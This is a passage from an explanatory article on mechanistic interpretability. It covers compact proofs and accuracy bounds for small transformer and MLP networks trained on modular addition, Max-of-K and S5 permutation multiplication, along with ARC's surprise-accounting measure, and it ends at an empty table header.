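The bound assumes that all the rectangles' errors have the same sign, as the factor-by-factor method did for attention matrices. But a rectangle is usually too high on one side of its phase and too low on the other, so these errors nearly cancel. If a frequency had 116 neurons with equal weights and evenly spaced phases, the true error would be less than 0.1%, but this method could not prove a bound below about 10%.

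The real phases are far less regular. At frequency 12, the gaps between them have a standard deviation of 0.049, close to their mean of 0.054, about as expected for random points on a circle. But 116 equally weighted neurons with random phases would typically give an error of around 30%, while the measured error is 5%. The neurons must therefore balance better than they would by chance, perhaps because their weights compensate for uneven gaps or because crowded stretches of the circle lie next to sparse ones.

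Yip and colleagues acknowledge that they don't completely understand this part. They would like to centre each rectangle on its own phase and account for the partial cancellation between neighbouring overlaps and gaps, but they don't know how to compute these effects efficiently.

In the networks studied by He et al., the averages of $\cos(n\varphi_i)$ and $\sin(n\varphi_i)$ over the neurons at one frequency are close to zero for $n$ from 1 to 4. This may help, because the error in the sum depends on similar averages. If we write $|\cos\theta|$ as a sum of waves, each wave adds an error proportional to a weighted average of this kind, for some even $n$. A program could compute about fifty of these averages, with one pass over the neurons for each. The waves shrink quickly, so the remaining ones could together add at most about 5% of the integral's average size. This might give a much tighter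 bound, still in time proportional to the number of neurons. He et al. don't attempt this, and their theorem about the network's output concerns an idealised network with $x^2$ in place of the ReLU.

### Which part of the network the bound covers

The proof bounds only the $|x|/2$ half of the ReLU layer, at each neuron's main frequency, so it doesn't give an accuracy bound for the whole network. For that, Yip and colleagues would also have to bound the $x/2$ half, the layer's constant terms, and the signals that reach the neurons or the logits through the residual connections. They list these as future work, along with a description of the whole network that a program can check in time linear in the network's parameter count. The phases and weights in the bound come from a Fourier analysis of the weight matrices, which is not part of the pass over the neurons.

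When the researchers fitted the pizza formula to the network's complete logits, $R^2$ was 0.86. The clock formula, which lacks the factor $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, reached 0.98. For the contribution of the absolute-value half alone, the pizza formula fit better, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the clock formula. So the bounded half does follow the pizza algorithm, but something outside it makes the final logits fit the clock formula better.

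The cause is a weak second signal. Most neurons also respond slightly at twice their main frequency, with a phase of about $2\varphi_i + \pi$. (In the main network, neurons at frequency 12 also respond at 24.) Treated as an integral, this signal contributes an amount proportional to

$$-\cos\big(\omega(a-b)\big)\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, $\cos(\omega(a-b))$ is close to $-1$, so the second signal raises the correct logit for the inputs where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

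Zhong and colleagues had found that the pizza formula fit much better, explaining 99% of the variance against 75% for clock. But they restricted the embedding to one circle at a time, which probably removed the signal at the doubled frequency. Such comparisons also need care because the two formulas overlap. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the functions in either formula explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits built from the other. The 0.86 for pizza is therefore weak evidence that the complete logits follow the pizza formula.

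Even if all the missing parts were negligible, the four bounds would be a little too loose to certify the answers. For example, if $a = b$, every pizza factor is 1. If the frequencies also have equal weight, each adds 4/3 to the correct logit on the scale of the bounds, and the correct logit exceeds the next largest by about 2.8 in total. The four bounds add up to 1.86 for each logit. If the correct logit is too low by that much and the other is too high by the same amount, the gap shrinks by 3.7 and the answer is wrong. The bounds would have to be about a quarter smaller to rule this out, and smaller still for inputs where some of the frequencies contribute little. The measured errors add up to only about 0.15 per logit, which is too small to change the real network's answers.

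Running this network on all 3,481 input pairs takes only a moment and is enough to guarantee its performance, so the bound is more useful as a test of the explanation. Earlier explanations could describe the ReLU layer only by listing its outputs, but the integral accounts for at least 30% to 52% of the main signal, depending on the frequency, without running the layer on any input.

### Later accounts of modular addition networks

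Several later papers revise the account of what these networks learn. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the clock and pizza algorithms are not distinct solutions. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs. In networks with ordinary learned attention, which were thought to use the clock algorithm, the signals entering the ReLU layer formed the same disc as in networks with constant attention. They conclude that the clock representation does not arise naturally.

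This widens the range of networks the integral might apply to. The proof requires each neuron to have the same phase for both inputs, which is largely true under learned attention as well. But learned attention weights vary with the input, so a proof would also have to bound that variation.

The exception is a design that passes the two embeddings to the ReLU layer side by side instead of adding them. Each neuron then has unrelated phases for $a$ and $b$. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if both phases are random and the output phase is their sum, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows. No pair of inputs is weak in that limit, because the factor that depends on $a - b$ now differs between neurons and averages out.

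A compact proof would be harder for this design, though. The sum approximates an integral over two phases, so the neurons have to cover a square instead of a circle. With only a hundred or so neurons, the gaps between them are about half a radian, so a bound based on slopes would probably be vacuous.

Other results bear on the step from a bound on the layer to a bound on accuracy. He and colleagues show that in their idealised network, the strongest wrong answers to $a + b$ are always $2a$ and $2b$, which score about half as much as the right one. The reason is that the pizza factor becomes a square when $x^2$ replaces the ReLU, and

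$$\cos^2\!\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\omega(a+b-c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos\big(\omega(2a-c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cos\big(\omega(2b-c)\big)$$

When many frequencies are present, the last two terms add up only at $c = 2a$ and $c = 2b$. A program could then check these two rivals closely and use a bound that takes less computation for the rest. The argument is weaker for networks with four frequencies, where other rivals, such as the one 19 steps away, also matter because they nearly match by chance.

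McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also prove that with this many random frequencies, the correct answer's lead grows, with high probability, in proportion to the number of frequencies. The total error bound also grows in proportion to that number. So a larger modulus would not require a much tighter bound for each frequency, while the number of pairs that brute force must check grows with the square of the modulus.

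It is less clear how much of this carries over to other tasks. Yip and colleagues describe a general method, the infinite-width lens. It involves ordering the neurons along one continuous variable, checking that each weight matches the spacing and that neighbouring neurons behave alike, and replacing the sum with an integral. In modular addition, the variable is the phase, and trigonometry gives the integral exactly. They found the work very labour-intensive even for modular addition, and think it will have practical use only if somebody automates it.

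## Proof length as a measure of how good an explanation is

The bound on the ReLU layer served mainly to test an explanation, and Gross and colleagues propose grading mechanistic explanations this way in general. If two proofs about the same network are equally long, the one with the tighter bound comes from the better explanation, and if their bounds are equally tight, the shorter one does. The rule doesn't rank two proofs when the longer one has the tighter bound.

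The rule needs both numbers because it is too easy to score well on faithfulness alone. As Gross pointed out to Filan, "the whole network" is a perfect explanation under causal scrubbing. Penalising explanations for having many parts doesn't solve this, because somebody could declare the whole network to be a single part. Counting the bits needed to describe what the network does doesn't work either. For a network that never errs, "it outputs the largest number" is a very short description, but it leaves out how the network does it. Proof length penalises both explanations. Taking the whole network as the explanation gives the brute-force proof, which is the longest of all, and a proof based only on "it outputs the largest number" still has to check every list.

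### The trade-off curve

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for the Max-of-K networks and ran each on all 151. One is brute force, one is the cubic proof, and the other 100 avoid examining every combination of three tokens. Those 100 differ mainly in how they treat EQKE and EU, which they can either multiply out or split into a low-rank piece and a bounded remainder. The table gives averages for lists of four numbers. (The next subsection defines the third column.)

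| Proof | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions | Accuracy bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 0.953 |
| No three-token combinations | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 0.702 |
| … with low-rank EQKE | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ | 0.675 |
| … with low-rank EU | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 0.633 |
| … with both low-rank | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 0.610 |
| … with EQKE bounded factor by factor | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ | 0.316 |
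| … with low-rank EU as well | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 0.283 |

An explanation has to beat the baseline of running the network on as many lists as the same amount of computation allows. By the published FLOP counts, $2^{25}$ FLOPs are enough to run the network on only four lists. Looking up entries in the five matrices takes much less computation, about a thousand operations per list, but still covers only about 33,000 lists, or 0.2% of them. The cubic proof certifies 95%. With $2^{21}$ FLOPs, the lookup method certifies about 0.01% of the lists, far below even the bound of 0.283.

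Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on this work, shows the strategies as a Pareto frontier, the set of proofs that no other proof beats on both length and tightness. In the table's rounded averages, only brute force, the cubic proof and the proof with a bound of 0.702 are on the frontier.

Filan suggested reducing the whole curve to one number. The baseline is a diagonal across a box, with proof length on one axis and the bound on the other, and the number is the share of the area above the diagonal that the explanations capture. However, this share depends on the scale of the length axis. On a linear axis, the cubic proof is practically at length zero, so it alone captures more than nine-tenths of the area. On a logarithmic axis from 1 FLOP to $2^{47}$, all the proofs together capture about half.

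Gross also objected that some of the area is out of reach for any explanation. A proof as short as one run of the network can probably certify at most one list. He would rather compare an explanation with the best possible proof of each length, but nobody knows what those proofs are. The measure can therefore rank two explanations but not show how much remains to be understood.

### Counting what an explanation leaves open

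To test whether shorter proofs use more understanding, Gross and colleagues measured understanding separately, using unexplained dimensionality. This is the number of free parameters one would still have to fill in by observation if the proof's structural assumptions were correct.

The count treats some parts of the computation as black boxes, about which the proof assumes nothing except the form of their inputs and outputs. Specifying a function that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two real numbers requires $64 \times 2 = 128$ numbers, so a black box of this form adds 128 dimensions. The unexplained dimensionality of a proof is the total over all its black boxes.

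For brute force the whole network is one black box. It takes one of $64^4$ lists and returns 64 logits, which makes

$$64^4 \times 64 = 2^{30}$$

dimensions, or about a billion. The cubic proof assumes that the network splits into paths, which leaves the five matrices as black boxes:

$$\underbrace{3 \times 64 \times 64}_{\text{EQKE, EVOU, EU}} + \underbrace{2 \times 4 \times 64}_{\text{EQKP, PVOU}} = 12{,}800 \approx 2^{14}$$

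For lists of twenty numbers, the count for brute force rises to $2^{126}$ while the count for the cubic proof is still about $2^{14}$.

Across all the strategies, longer proofs leave more dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, but it is weaker than it looks. It comes mostly from the gaps between brute force, the cubic proof and everything else, and it disappears among the shorter proofs in the table. The proof with low-rank EQKE leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the one that multiplies EQKE out, but takes slightly more FLOPs. Adding a low-rank treatment of EU then raises the number of unexplained dimensions from $2^{12}$ to $2^{13}$, perhaps because a program that doesn't multiply EU out has to treat its two factors, which have 4,096 entries between them, as black boxes.

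Some correlation is also built into the definitions. A program that has no information about a black box must go through its entries one by one, so a proof with many unexplained dimensions can hardly be short. Lawrence Chan developed the metric to clarify the paper's main message, so it isn't an independent check on proof length. The metric does make precise the message that an explanation shortens a proof by reducing the number of things the program must enumerate.

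A low count of unexplained dimensions does not show that an explanation is true. The assumption that a network always answers 63 leaves no dimensions unexplained, but it describes the Max-of-K networks very badly, and only the accuracy bound shows this.

### Do better-fitting networks get tighter bounds?

The other half of the claim is that faithful explanations give tighter bounds at a fixed proof length. Gross and colleagues tested this with the explanation that EQKE has rank one. EQKE is close to rank one in every network, but closer in some than in others, and the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ of its first two singular values measures how close. The ratio averages about 620, with a standard deviation of 130.

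They took the proofs that rely on a rank-one approximation and plotted the tightness for each network against this ratio. For each type of proof, networks with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds. The trend was clearest for the strategy that uses singular values to bound the remainder of EQKE, where the best-fitting line was

$$\frac{b}{\bar{s}} = 0.00020\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2} + 0.44, \qquad R^2 = 0.41$$

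So the ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness between networks. The same strategy gave an upward slope in all four of the other settings:

| Numbers in list | Vocabulary | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.00020 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 64 | 0.00015 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 64 | 0.000074 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 128 | 0.000085 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 64 | 0.000098 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

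With 151 networks in each setting, the pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small. For lists of four, the line predicts a tightness of about 0.56 for an average network, and a ratio one standard deviation higher adds only 0.026. The linear trend can't continue to much higher ratios, because proofs of this family reach a tightness of only about 0.70 even when they treat EQKE exactly.

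A bigger problem is that the test is partly circular. The strategy with the clearest trend limits the remainder's row differences to $\sqrt{2}$ times its largest singular value. If the program has removed exactly the leading component of EQKE, that singular value is $\sigma_2$, so a larger $\sigma_2$ loosens the bound by arithmetic alone. The experiment does show that other differences between networks don't outweigh this effect. The upward trends for the other strategies are better evidence, since most of those strategies don't use $\sigma_2$ directly.

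The test also applies a single explanation to different networks, although the measure is meant to compare explanations. Comparing rival explanations of the same network would be a more direct test, and later work did this for networks that multiply group elements.

### Why more understanding goes with weaker bounds

The table of proofs seems to contradict the claim, because the proofs that use the most knowledge of the network have the worst bounds, and brute force, which uses none, has the best. The Topos Institute slides list this as a puzzle.

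Gross and colleagues call it an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. For example, a hospital can have a lower death rate than its rivals for every type of patient but a higher one overall, because it treats more of the serious cases. Similarly, better understanding goes with tighter bounds among proofs of the same class, but the classes that use the most understanding also have the shortest proofs. Shortening a proof loses information unless the network is perfectly compressible, so those proofs tend to have looser bounds.

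The fair comparison is therefore between proofs of the same length, and among these, more understanding gives better bounds. Proofs that take about $2^{21}$ FLOPs and bound EU with singular values alone certify almost nothing. Using knowledge of how EU behaves raises the bound to 0.633 for about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues find that the most extensive understanding gives the largest improvements over the default.

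The label "Simpson's paradox" fits only loosely, because it describes the same variable having opposite trends within and across groups. Here the variable changes, since "more understanding" means a closer fit to rank one within a class but fewer unexplained dimensions across classes.

Gross and colleagues add that weak bounds suggest gaps in current understanding, and they expect the bounds to improve as interpretability matures. Someone who accepts this could mistakenly count every good bound as a success for the measure and every weak one as a failure of interpretability. The measure is testable only if someone can say in advance which missing piece of understanding would improve a given bound.

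### Objections to the measure

This measure doesn't count the computation used to find a proof, so a proof can contain results obtained by brute force. The shorter Max-of-K proofs come close to this by including a table of gaps, with one entry for each combination of last number, largest number and number of free positions. An entry of 3 means that the network is certainly right if every smaller number in the list is at least 3 below the largest. Gross and colleagues found the entries with a search that took longer than the brute-force proof. In the network they studied by hand, most gaps were between 1 and 5, and relying on them left about 6.9% of lists outside the proof's guarantee.

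The defence is that the program still has to store and check the table. The table has at most 16,384 entries, a thousandth of the number of lists, so it can't hold a separate answer for each list. It works only because the network treats lists with similar gaps alike. But a machine with enough computing power might find a short proof that no person understands. Such a proof would show that the network's behaviour has a compact explanation, but somebody would still have to extract it.

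Proof length also depends on the proof system and on what one counts. Proof lengths can differ by a constant factor even between two systems that Gross and colleagues accept, so small differences in length mean little.

The choice between FLOPs and growth rates matters more. The proof with low-rank EQKE takes more FLOPs than the one that multiplies EQKE out, and its bound is looser, so the rank-one explanation looks worthless by this measure. But the low-rank calculation grows more slowly with the vocabulary, so a FLOP count on a toy network can penalise the explanation that would help most in a large one. The growth rate of the complete proof doesn't show this advantage either, because both proofs still multiply out EVOU, so one has to compare them part by part.

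Gross told Filan that he would grade the depth of an explanation by how the time needed for the proof grows. Running a network on a dataset takes time proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of inputs. He would consider an explanation pretty good if a proof only had to go over the parameters once and the dataset once, because the time would then grow with the sum of the two numbers instead of their product.

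A lookup table may sometimes be the best possible explanation of a network. If a network has memorised a thousand unrelated facts, no proof can be much shorter than checking them all, so a long proof doesn't mean that anyone has failed to understand the network. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation when no better one exists. A long proof is likewise good enough when no shorter one exists, but applying this standard requires knowing the best possible proof, which nobody does. A network that generalises from its training data should allow a shorter proof, since it must treat some inputs alike.

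A loose bound may also be due to noise. Gross says a proof has to explain both how an idealised network could compute the answer and how this particular network approximates that computation. The first part usually takes very little work. He told Filan that "essentially all" of the work in the Max-of-K and group proofs goes into error terms, which belong to the second part. He compared the task to explaining how a person grows, which would require describing the growth processes and also showing that no molecule in the body acts like a poison, because some poisons are lethal in tiny doses.

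This means that proof length mostly measures something interpretability researchers rarely try to explain. Gross replies that, in practice, whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he found on closer inspection that he hadn't understood that part of the network. EVOU in Max-of-K is an example. It copies 64 tokens through vectors of width 32, so it can't be an exact copying matrix. Gross and colleagues think they failed to bound it with little computation partly because they don't understand how it still copies the tokens.

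The reply is less convincing for the remainder of EQKE, which is close to random. Gross believes the main structure of these networks is already known and that only subtle coincidences among the noise terms remain. If so, a bound of 0.28 makes the explanation look much worse than it is.

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the Max-of-K proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They write in the abstract that shorter proofs "seem to require and provide more mechanistic understanding", but there is little evidence for "provide". They do show how to infer facts about a network from which proofs work best on it. For instance, replacing every row of $EU$ with the average row barely changes the bound, so the direct path must depend little on the query token. Similarly, if a bound on $EU$ improves when the program first removes the component that all query tokens share, that component must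 be strong in the embedding and $U$ must not filter it out. Both findings are modest, and the first was already visible in a plot of the matrix.

The evidence that shorter proofs require more understanding is stronger but incomplete. Gross told Filan, more boldly, that finding proofs of reasonable size is in some sense "understanding-complete". The 102 proof strategies are consistent with this, but people who had already studied the network designed all of them, and nobody has shown that a search without such knowledge would fail. Gross says that knowing the network gets its answer by attending to a single token is enough for the cubic proof.

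### Surprise accounting

ARC has proposed a similar measure for heuristic explanations, which estimate a quantity instead of bounding it. Proof length and tightness are in different units, so one can't add them up. Surprise accounting expresses both sides in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a correct guess about a coin toss has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts the explanation's free parameters, or the number of times that something in it just happened to work out, and corresponds to proof length. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation, and corresponds to tightness. The explanation with the lower total is better. ARC compares this to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to choose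 between statistical models that weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the eight inputs through their own seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate joins the two halves. NOT gates are scattered throughout. The circuit looks random, but it always outputs TRUE.

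With no explanation, each of the $2^8 = 256$ possible inputs is equally likely to give TRUE or FALSE. The surprise is 1 bit per input, or 256 bits in total, which matches the number of cases a brute-force proof would check.

Now suppose one notices that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/0.75) \approx 106.25$ bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

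The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. There are 15 pairs, so noticing this adds 15 bits.

The pattern means that the two halves tend to disagree. In the first layer the paired signals are exact opposites, a correlation of $-1$. What happens next depends on the gates they enter. If one is an AND and the other an OR, the outputs are opposites again. If both gates are of the same type, the outputs agree half the time, as unrelated signals would. Without knowing the gate types, one should expect the correlation to halve at each layer, to $-0.125$ at the final gate. The probability that at least one of its two inputs is TRUE is then

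$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.125 = 0.78125$$

and the remaining surprise is about 91.17 bits. With the 16 bits for the explanation, the total is 107.17. The 15 extra bits have reduced it by less than a tenth of a bit.

The last pattern is that the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. This takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws ("not both" means "at least one is not"), the bottom half computes the negation of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so no surprise is left.

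| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| … and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| … and the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation is also a proof, but the two before it are not. If we know only that the last gate is an OR, we can't certify any input, so the best provable bound is still 0%. Surprise accounting counts this partial knowledge. It also works where no short proof is likely to exist, as with a cryptographic hash function, where we can do little better than treat the output as random.

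ARC's measure also gives a way to tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it, and joining the halves with an OR. The steps after the random choice fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that could otherwise have gone either way, the same number as the total surprise of the final explanation. When the total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Applying this test to a trained network would require an estimate of how much optimisation the training applied.

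However, the second term is only an estimate and can be wrong, like any heuristic explanation. The first term depends on a convention, as proof length depends on the proof system. Counting an OR gate as 1 bit assumes that an AND gate was equally likely, which is natural for a circuit built from random gates. For the weights of a trained network, it is much less obvious which alternatives to treat as equally likely. ARC hopes to avoid choosing explanations by hand. It would start from a generic explanation with many free parameters and adjust them to minimise total surprise while the network is training.

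## Testing rival explanations: networks that multiply group elements

Two teams had reverse-engineered networks that multiply permutations and reported different algorithms, so these networks allow a direct test of proof length as a measure of explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third explanation that contains parts of both, and compared the accuracy bounds derived from the explanations.

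A permutation of five objects rearranges them among five places. There are $5! = 120$ permutations. The product $xy$ means doing $y$ first, then $x$, and the order matters. With three objects ABC, swapping the first two places and then the last two gives BCA, but the opposite order gives CAB.

The 120 permutations form a group called $S_5$. A group is a set with a way of combining any two elements such that $(xy)z = x(yz)$, one element (the identity, $e$) changes nothing, and every element $x$ has an inverse $x^{-1}$ that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 58 also form a group under addition modulo 59.

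The network reads $x$ and $y$ and gives a logit to each of the 120 possible answers $z$. It has no attention, only one layer of $m = 128$ ReLU neurons. Once we multiply adjacent weight matrices together, each neuron $i$ comes down to three lists of 120 numbers, $l_i$, $r_i$ and $u_i$, and the logit of $z$ is

$$f(z \mid x, y) = \beta(z) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big)$$

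where $\beta$ is a constant for each answer. There are only $120^2 = 14{,}400$ input pairs, so brute force takes about 221 million multiplications. As with modular addition, the proof's main use is therefore to test the explanation.

### Matrices or cosets

A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ so that $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. $S_5$ has seven irreducible representations. One of them, the sign, assigns the number $+1$ to permutations made of an even number of swaps and $-1$ to those made of an odd number. Another, the standard representation, comes from rearranging five perpendicular unit vectors, one for each place. Every permutation leaves the sum of the five vectors unchanged, and its action on the four dimensions perpendicular to that sum gives a $4 \times 4$ matrix.

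In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and scores each answer $z$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(xyz^{-1})$. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of places a permutation leaves unchanged. It is 4 for the identity and at most 2 for any other permutation, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

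They had good evidence. In the network they studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and these two representations accounted for nearly all of the input weights. Removing the part of the ReLU layer's output that matches the standard matrix of $xy$ raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.79 from uniform guessing.

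Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign that it multiplies matrices, apart from the one-number sign representation. They noticed that most neurons take only a few distinct input values. For instance, a neuron's response to $y$ might depend only on where $y$ moves the object in place 5. This divides the 120 permutations into five sets of 24, called cosets. Each coset comes from multiplying every member of a subgroup (here, the 24 permutations that leave place 5 alone) by one fixed element.

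Their worked example is a neuron with these input values:

| Place $p$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r(y)$ if $y$ moves the object in place 5 to place $p$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| $l(x)$ if $x$ moves the object in place $p$ to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when both rows refer to the same $p$, which means $xy$ moves the object in place 5 to place 1. If the sum is positive, the neuron lowers the logits of all answers that make this move. If the sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero, so the network needs a second neuron with opposite signs to cover those cases. With neurons for all 25 possible moves from one place to another, the network can determine the product by elimination.

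The evidence for this account was also good. Across 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on permutations of six objects, the vast majority of neurons were almost exactly constant within cosets. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks.

Experiments could support both accounts because the two algorithms produce similar logits. If each pair of neurons were a perfect switch that subtracted 1 from the logits of the answers it ruled out, the total penalty for $z$ would be the number of places from which $z$ and $xy$ send objects to different destinations. This number equals 4 minus the trace of the standard matrix of $xyz^{-1}$, so ideal versions of both algorithms produce the same logits up to a constant. Stander and colleagues argue more generally that counting shared cosets produces logits that correlate with traces.

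Real neurons are imperfect switches. In the example, the two neurons' combined output varies from 2 to 8 when they should be on. Wu and colleagues point out that many choices of input values would cancel in the right places, but that some of these would make the network perform badly. The coset account doesn't determine which values the network uses or how the neurons' outputs combine. The representation account has a similar gap, because it treats the ReLU step that supposedly multiplies the matrices as a black box.

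### Five numbers that every neuron shares

The missing fact is that neurons in the same circuit use the same values. In the simplest circuit for the standard representation, there are five numbers $a_1, \dots, a_5$, one for each place, and 25 neurons, one for each move from a place $i$ to a place $j$. Write $y(i)$ for the place to which $y$ moves the object in place $i$. Up to scaling, the neuron for the move from $i$ to $j$ outputs

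$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{x^{-1}(j)} - a_{y(i)}\big)$$

The neuron in the table has this form, with $i = 5$, $j = 1$ and $a = (4, 2, 0, -2, -4)$.

In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the places correspond to five evenly spaced vectors $b_1, \dots, b_5$ in four dimensions, and the matrices of the standard representation permute them. They call any set of vectors that a representation permutes a $\rho$-set. The five numbers are the dot products of these vectors with one fixed vector $\mathbf{a}$, and the neuron's weights are

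$$l(x) = b_j^\top \rho(x)\,\mathbf{a}, \qquad r(y) = -\mathbf{a}^\top \rho(y)\, b_i, \qquad u(z) = -b_j^\top \rho(z)\, b_i$$

These are combinations of the entries of $\rho$, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and they are also constant on cosets. Any list of weights with both properties has this form. The new information is mainly about how a neuron's three lists relate to each other and how different neurons are related.

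To see why the circuit works, write the answer as $z = xwy$. Here $w$ is the extra permutation that one would have to insert between $y$ and $x$ to get $z$, so $z$ is correct exactly when $w = e$. Now add up the 25 neurons and relabel the terms using $p = x^{-1}(j)$ and $q = y(i)$. As $i$ and $j$ run through all five places, so do $p$ and $q$. The dot product $b_j \cdot b_{z(i)}$ becomes $b_p \cdot b_{w(q)}$, which is $4/5$ if $w$ moves $q$ to $p$ and $-1/5$ otherwise. The logit is therefore

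$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{p,q} \mathrm{ReLU}(a_p - a_q) \;-\; \sum_q \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_{w(q)} - a_q\big)$$

The first sum is the same for every answer. The second is zero for the correct answer, because $w$ then moves nothing. If the five numbers all differ, then for any other answer $w$ moves at least one object to a place with a higher number, which lowers the logit. With the numbers from the example, the correct answer has a logit of 8 and the wrong ones have logits between −4 and 6.

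Since $x$ and $y$ no longer appear, the correct answer's lead is the same for all 14,400 inputs. Multiplying $x$ on the left or $y$ on the right by a permutation only relabels the answers. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, and the trained networks have it approximately.

The formula also differs a little from the trace. The trace gives the same score to every answer for which $w$ is a single swap, while this circuit penalises swaps more heavily when they are between places with very different numbers. That may be part of why traces left 15% of the variation in the logits unexplained.

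Most networks combine a circuit like this with a smaller one for the sign representation. The smaller circuit needs only two neurons and the constant term $\beta$, and it favours answers for which $w$ is even. The coset account leaves out $\beta$, although $\beta$ is large in practice.

The explanation also resolves a puzzle from the earlier work. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer representations with small matrices, but their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another one that also has $4 \times 4$ matrices. The smallest $\rho$-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. The six-dimensional representation would take 400 neurons, more than the 128 in each of their 50 networks, and none of them learned it.

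### The proof

The program that computes the bound takes the network's weights and a set of labels as input. For each neuron, the labels specify its representation, its $\rho$-set, and the values of $\mathbf{a}$, $b_i$ and $b_j$. An automated procedure finds the labels by fitting the weights to representations, decomposing the fitted matrices and clustering the resulting vectors.

The program verifies the labels by checking that the representation permutes each set of vectors, that all neurons in a set share the same $\mathbf{a}$, and that these neurons have equal overall strength. It then builds an idealised network that follows the formulas exactly. Wrong labels therefore lower the bound without making it invalid.

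Because the idealised network is symmetric, the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one, $M$, is the same for every input. The program therefore finds $M$ by running the network once, with $x = y = e$, instead of 14,400 times.

The program still has to bound the difference between the real network and the idealised one. Let $h(x,y)$ be the list of the 128 neurons' outputs and $u(z)$ the list of their output weights for answer $z$, with a tilde for the idealised versions. Then for every $z$,

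$$|f - \tilde f| \;\le\; \max_z \|u(z) - \tilde u(z)\| \cdot \|h\| \;+\; \max_z \|\tilde u(z)\| \cdot \|h - \tilde h\| \;+\; \max_z |\beta(z) - \tilde\beta(z)|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. This uses the fact that a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. The program computes each maximum over $z$ once. For each input pair it then needs only the lengths of two lists of 128 numbers, instead of 120 separate logits.

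To get the total error $L(x,y)$, the program adds the exact amount by which the idealised network's logit for the correct answer exceeds the real network's. The real network must be right on any pair where $M > L(x,y)$, so the accuracy bound is the share of such pairs.

The program's running time grows as $m|G|^2$, where $|G|$ is the number of group elements, while brute force grows as $m|G|^3$. The program still visits every pair $(x, y)$. A looser version that bounds the contributions of $x$ and $y$ separately would take time proportional to $m|G|$.

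The step that uses vector lengths ignores direction, much as the norm bounds did for the remainder of EQKE. It is good enough here only because the real weights of many networks are very close to the idealised ones.

### The bounds

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, each on a sample 40% as large as the full set of pairs. They also wrote a coset-based program that averages each neuron's weights over its cosets and uses the worst case wherever the coset explanation doesn't determine the weights.

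| Proof | Mean accuracy bound | Mean running time | Time grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
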